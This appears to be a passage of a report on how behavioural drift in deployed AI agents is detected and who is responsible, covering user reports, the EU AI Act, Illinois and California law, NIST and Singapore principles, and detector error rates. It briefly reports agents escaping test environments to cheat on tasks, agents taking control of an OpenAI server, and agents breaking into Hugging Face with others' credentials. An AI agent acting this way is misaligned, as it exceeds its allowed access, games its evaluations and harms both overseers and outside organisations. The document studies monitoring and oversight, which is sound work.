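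The published accounts mention some of these quieter catches. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes discarded the most likely next word, and added a workaround. It described the problem in detail only in its 2025 post-mortem, because removing the workaround had exposed another fault. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents controlled an internal server. That discovery might also have stayed private if other agents hadn't broken into Hugging Face a week later.

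The table leaves out many cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. If a complete log also recorded who noticed each incident and when, it would show how often controllers detect problems themselves.

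The record can also make users look more reliable than they are, because post-mortems cover periods when complaints turned out to be justified. Users also complain about models that haven't changed, and those complaints seldom lead to a published investigation. Anthropic had difficulty in August 2025 because early reports of a real fault looked like these routine complaints. Judging how reliable users are would require knowing how often a rise in complaints reflects a real change, which can't be determined from these accounts.

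The incidents on record leave out drift that nobody noticed, and they over-represent changes that are easy to see, such as a model flattering users or a coding agent repeating itself. So they give little guidance on who would notice if an agent skipped getting a second quote slightly more often than before.

### Users and affected outsiders as detectors

Users and affected outsiders, who are not on the list of four parties, made half of the first detections in the table. No outside auditor or identity system was first in any of the cases. The selection problem makes the cases a weak basis for ranking the parties, but they show that users and affected outsiders can notice things that the controller's tests miss.

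Counting users as part of the controller only partly solves the problem. Users direct an agent's work, but Anthropic's customers couldn't inspect the server that handled their requests or undo a faulty update, so they could only report what they saw. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or published reproducible examples allowed it to identify and fix the faults in 2026. A vague complaint that the agent seems worse is much harder to act on, so the quality of the reporting channel affects how soon the controller can respond.

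Hugging Face doesn't fit the role of third-party verifier well either. It hadn't agreed to check the agents and had no access to their instructions or history. But it knew what normal activity on its own systems looked like, had strong reasons to investigate, and had the power to shut the intruders out. It was able to act before anyone knew whose agents they were.

Most affected outsiders are in a weaker position. A supplier that stops receiving the procurement agent's quote requests can't tell whether the agent has drifted or the company has found somebody cheaper. It also needs to know whom to contact. An agent's credential could provide that information only if the agent presented its own. The agents that entered Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and the two companies made the connection only because OpenAI got in touch.

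## How do laws, standards and proposals divide the task?

The EU AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties to monitor an AI system in use, but they wouldn't cover the procurement agent. They apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people's credit, and ordinary purchasing isn't on the Act's list. They would apply if the company also used an agent to shortlist job applicants. Suppose that agent gradually began to reject more people with career gaps.

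### The EU AI Act

The Act places the main duty on the provider, here the firm that developed and sold the recruitment agent, whether or not it trained the model inside. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its use, and to check that the agent still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and tell the provider and the regulator.

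These duties cover gradual drift because they apply for as long as the system is in use, whether or not anyone announces a change. Article 15 also addresses one cause of drift directly by requiring measures against feedback loops in systems that keep learning, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in a report on managing the risks of agents. A recruitment agent could create such a loop by treating its own past shortlists as evidence of what a good applicant looks like.

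But the Act doesn't say how many decisions a provider must review or how quickly it must detect a change. A provider that reviewed a few hundred decisions a year would be monitoring the agent but would probably miss a small change in how it treats career gaps. The deployer may miss it too if the provider's instructions don't mention career gaps. A company that builds a recruitment agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

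The Act separately requires a new conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before use) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't require the change to be intentional, so drift could qualify. In practice the rule will mostly catch deliberate changes, because unnoticed drift won't prompt a new assessment.

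An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so it is too early to know how well those duties work.

### Audits in Illinois and two California bills

Illinois has gone further than the EU in one respect, by requiring an outside verifier for the companies that train the most powerful models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that under SB 315, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its internal controls and its compliance with the Act. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

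The law concerns much more serious matters than purchasing. Like the frontier laws in California and New York, it covers only the most severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the law excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. That exclusion could matter for drift, because an agent's memory, tools and instructions are outside the model.

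Within this narrow field, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a deliberate change by deploying a new or "substantially modified" model. The annual audit could cover gradual change indirectly. If a developer had promised continuous monitoring in its published safety framework and the auditor found none, the developer would have a compliance problem. However, an auditor can confirm that monitoring exists without measuring whether the model's behaviour has changed, and a change that begins just after one audit could go unaudited for almost a year.

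The Illinois law does more to protect the auditor's independence, although the developer still hires the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days. A redacted version of the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

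Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who may audit or certify AI. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. Each body's standards would determine whether a certificate covered gradual drift. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report auditors' misconduct. It wouldn't require anyone to look for drift.

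### What the standards bodies have settled

Bengio and colleagues divide the work most explicitly in their report accompanying the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on priorities for AI safety research. The report has no legal force. Under its principle on identity, model developers signal material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or a capability upgrade. Deployers manage renewed attestation, which means getting fresh signed evidence of what the agent is and what it runs on, both after these signals and when the agent itself changes.

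For the procurement agent, this would mean that a model replacement is announced instead of made silently. But the model developer decides which changes are material, and an update that seems trivial across millions of customers could still triple the rate at which one company's agent skips second quotes. The procedure also needs an event to trigger it. If months of notes slowly lead the agent to favour one supplier, no single event would tell anyone to renew the attestation.

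A separate principle, on runtime assurance, does address gradual drift. Bengio and colleagues want developers and deployers to be able to detect when an agent has drifted from its validated state and correct it before it does harm. They say detection must run independently of the agent and not rely on its own reports, which fits the evidence on self-monitoring. They don't specify who should run it, and the developer may build it, the platform may provide it or someone may operate it independently. A company could therefore assume that its cloud provider was watching for drift while the provider assumed that the agent's developer was.

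US standards work has concentrated on access. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should include, how to revoke its keys and how to keep tamper-proof logs. Their question closest to drift was whether permissions can update when an agent's context changes, for example when it gains new tools. They didn't ask who should notice when an agent starts using the same tools differently. They also left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first project, although a marketplace that receives a stranger's purchasing agent has to deal with them.

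The paper received more than 600 responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of them on a new resource hub. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) In August, NIST drew on the comments in a post about shared passwords, long-lived keys, overly broad access and too many requests for human approval.

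NIST followed with ten design tenets in October, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises. They would make each agent traceable to whoever launched it, keep its access temporary and revocable, and record its actions in a trail that it can't alter. The trail would be an excellent source for counting skipped quotes, but someone would still have to count them. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and it hasn't yet published its practice guide.

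Companies that answered a separate NIST request, on securing agents, were more interested in behaviour. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents considered continuous monitoring essential but immature, and that several thought logging standards were underdeveloped. The software company Elastic proposed a security operations centre that would learn how agents normally behave, isolate suspicious ones and reverse their actions before the damage spread, which would give the deployer's security team most of the work.

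None of these laws and standards requires a particular party to keep a behavioural baseline for an ordinary business agent. The AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems and the Illinois law's only to catastrophic harm, while the Singapore principles let several parties do the task without assigning it to one. Neither NIST's concept paper nor the Singapore principle on drift detection gives suppliers or other outsiders a role.

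### Who pays for a missed change, and who for a false alarm?

A party's willingness to look for drift depends partly on what the party would lose by missing it. There is some evidence on this, but most of what follows is argument.

When the procurement agent drifts, the company pays higher prices. The model provider loses only if the company notices and takes its business elsewhere. The supplier that wins orders without competition gains, and the marketplace may gain too if it earns a percentage of each sale. Both are therefore unlikely to volunteer reports of missing quote requests, even though the marketplace has some of the best records. The suppliers that no longer receive requests lose business, but they have no contract under which to complain.

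Legal liability could shift some of the cost of harm to whoever was best placed to prevent it. The Illinois law does little of this because, according to MultiState, only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A customer harmed by a developer's poor monitoring can't sue under that law, though a contract could give the customer a claim. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes that agents need a certificate of safe behaviour before they act in sensitive settings, and that insurers take the certificate into account. An insurer that had to pay for undetected drift would have a reason to insist on monitoring.

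False alarms also harm the company by taking up staff time and delaying orders. An auditor or credential issuer that raises one may lose the client, which gives it a reason to wait for stronger evidence next time.

Frequent alarms also make people careless. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, warns that people who receive too many requests from agents get used to clicking "allow" without thinking. NIST compares this to a known attack on logins, in which an intruder sends repeated approval requests until the victim accepts one. This evidence concerns approval requests, not drift alarms, but a purchasing manager who had dismissed ten false alarms in a row would probably not read the eleventh closely.

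Reporting a change can be riskier than overlooking it. A model provider that announced every small update would invite customers to blame it for unrelated faults. A deployer that admitted to months of drift might have to answer to its customers and auditors. Employees risk their jobs, as the disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October suggest. Illinois has tried to make reporting safer for them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's whistleblower obligations begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits.

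### When a second detector helps

Every party has blind spots and reasons to ignore drift, so most proposals combine several detectors. This helps less when the detectors fail for the same reasons.

Suppose the company uses a program that counts missing quotes and a model that reads the agent's transcripts, and each misses 30% of changes. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same change 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But suppose both rely on the same log, and for 20% of changes the log omits the evidence, so neither can detect them. To miss 30% overall, each detector must also miss 10 points' worth of the changes that the log does record, which is 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5% of them. If those remaining misses are independent, the share that both miss is

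$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.125^2 \approx 0.21$$

The second detector has cut misses from 30% to 21%, though the company might have expected 9%. A third detector of the same quality would cut them only to about 20% if it read the same log. A much worse one, which missed half of all changes, would cut them to about 11% if it used the marketplace's records and failed independently of the first two. The company should therefore pay for a second source of records before it buys another detector for the same log.

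Using a second detector increases false alarms, whichever records the detectors use. If each detector falsely flags an agent in 2% of weeks, at least one of the two will do so in 1 − 0.98², or almost 4%, of weeks. A company with 150 agents would have about six falsely flagged each week, compared with three if it used one detector.

A company could avoid most false alarms by acting only when both detectors report a change. If their errors are independent, both would raise a false alarm in only 0.04% of weeks. But this rule would miss 51% of changes, more than a single detector would, because the company wouldn't act on a change that either detector missed.

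### What to do when detectors disagree

A better approach is to base the response on how many detectors have raised an alarm. Suppose drift begins in 1% of weeks, the two detectors have the error rates above, and their errors are independent. The chance that the agent has drifted is then 93% if both raise an alarm and about 10% if only one does.

The right response then depends on what each option costs. Suppose the procurement agent's drift costs $1,000 a week in higher prices. Stopping the agent for a week would cost $10,000 in delays, while paying a clerk to check for second quotes would cost $300 and prevent nearly all of the loss. The clerk is worth paying for when the chance of drift is above 30%, so the company should use the clerk when both detectors raise an alarm. When only one does, somebody should look at the log. Stopping the agent is never worthwhile for drift this mild, but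 it would be, perhaps after a single alarm, if the agent might be sending customers' data to strangers.

Agreement between the detectors is weaker evidence of drift if they share a cause of false alarms. Suppose half of each detector's false alarms come from the same harmless event, such as a storm that makes many orders urgent. When both detectors raised an alarm, the chance of real drift would be only about 33%, and the clerk would barely be worth the $300 she costs.

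Several existing designs grade the response in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's AGENTSAFE, whose "containment ladder" first slows an agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources and finally shuts it down permanently. A scheme from Amazon's cloud business automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event. Both base the response on how serious an anomaly seems. The calculation above adds a second factor, the likelihood that the alarm is right.

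### Baselines, alarms and the right to suspend

A combined design must also specify who does what before and after an alarm. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) gives an unusually large role to the service that receives the agent's requests. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and has no official standing. Each agent carries a signed "passport", which in the draft's example belongs to a procurement bot and lasts three months. A service such as the supplier marketplace checks the passport at a "Trust Gate" before carrying out any request. The gate can turn away an agent with a record of unusual behaviour, even if the agent has permission to make a payment.

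The table compares this with the Singapore report and with KYA, Quadri's software for detecting edited configurations.

| Decision | Bengio and colleagues | Sharif | KYA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the baseline? | Left open. The developer, the platform or an independent operator may run drift detection. | Each service can judge the agent against its past behaviour. | The company, as a hash of approved settings |
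| Who approves a new one? | The deployer manages renewed attestation. | The issuer signs a new passport, and each organisation sets its own trust policy. | The company |
| Who receives alarms? | The deployer, which sets up alerts on the logs | The service's Trust Gate takes unusual behaviour into account. | The company |
| Who may suspend the agent? | Human operators, at thresholds the deployer sets | Any service can refuse a request, and the agent's identity must be revocable. | The company. A central service can recommend stricter settings. |
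| What if detectors disagree? | The principles on monitoring and interruption don't rank them. | Each organisation weighs the signals under its own policy. | The company decides by default whether to accept the central service's recommendation. |

KYA is the clearest of the three, but it gives nearly every decision to the company, whose managers may benefit from the drift. Sharif's design spreads decisions more widely, but it requires services that can take part. In a survey of more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents, Sharif found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages.

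Approving new baselines can hide gradual drift. If the company replaces its baseline every Monday with the previous week's figures, and the agent's skip rate climbs by a tenth of a percentage point a week, the rate will go from 1% to 3% in 20 weeks without triggering an alarm, because each week has only about one more skipped quote than the last. Renewed attestation has the same weakness if the deployer signs whatever is running. The company can prevent this by comparing every new baseline with the first one it approved and requiring a written reason for any increase in skipped quotes.

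A company may have the right to suspend an agent without being able to do so itself. In the Singapore report, deployers choose the threshold for intervention, but whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing what it has done. If a company buys an agent that the vendor runs, it may decide that the agent must stop and then have to wait for the vendor to cancel the agent's orders. The contract should specify how quickly the vendor must act and whether the vendor may ask for proof first.

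Organisations can disagree about an agent just as detectors can. The marketplace might refuse the procurement agent because it is requesting fewer quotes, even though the company has already investigated and found that two suppliers have merged. Under Sharif's design, the marketplace can keep refusing the agent while another accepts it. This limits the damage from one service's mistake, but the company may have to explain the merger to each marketplace separately.
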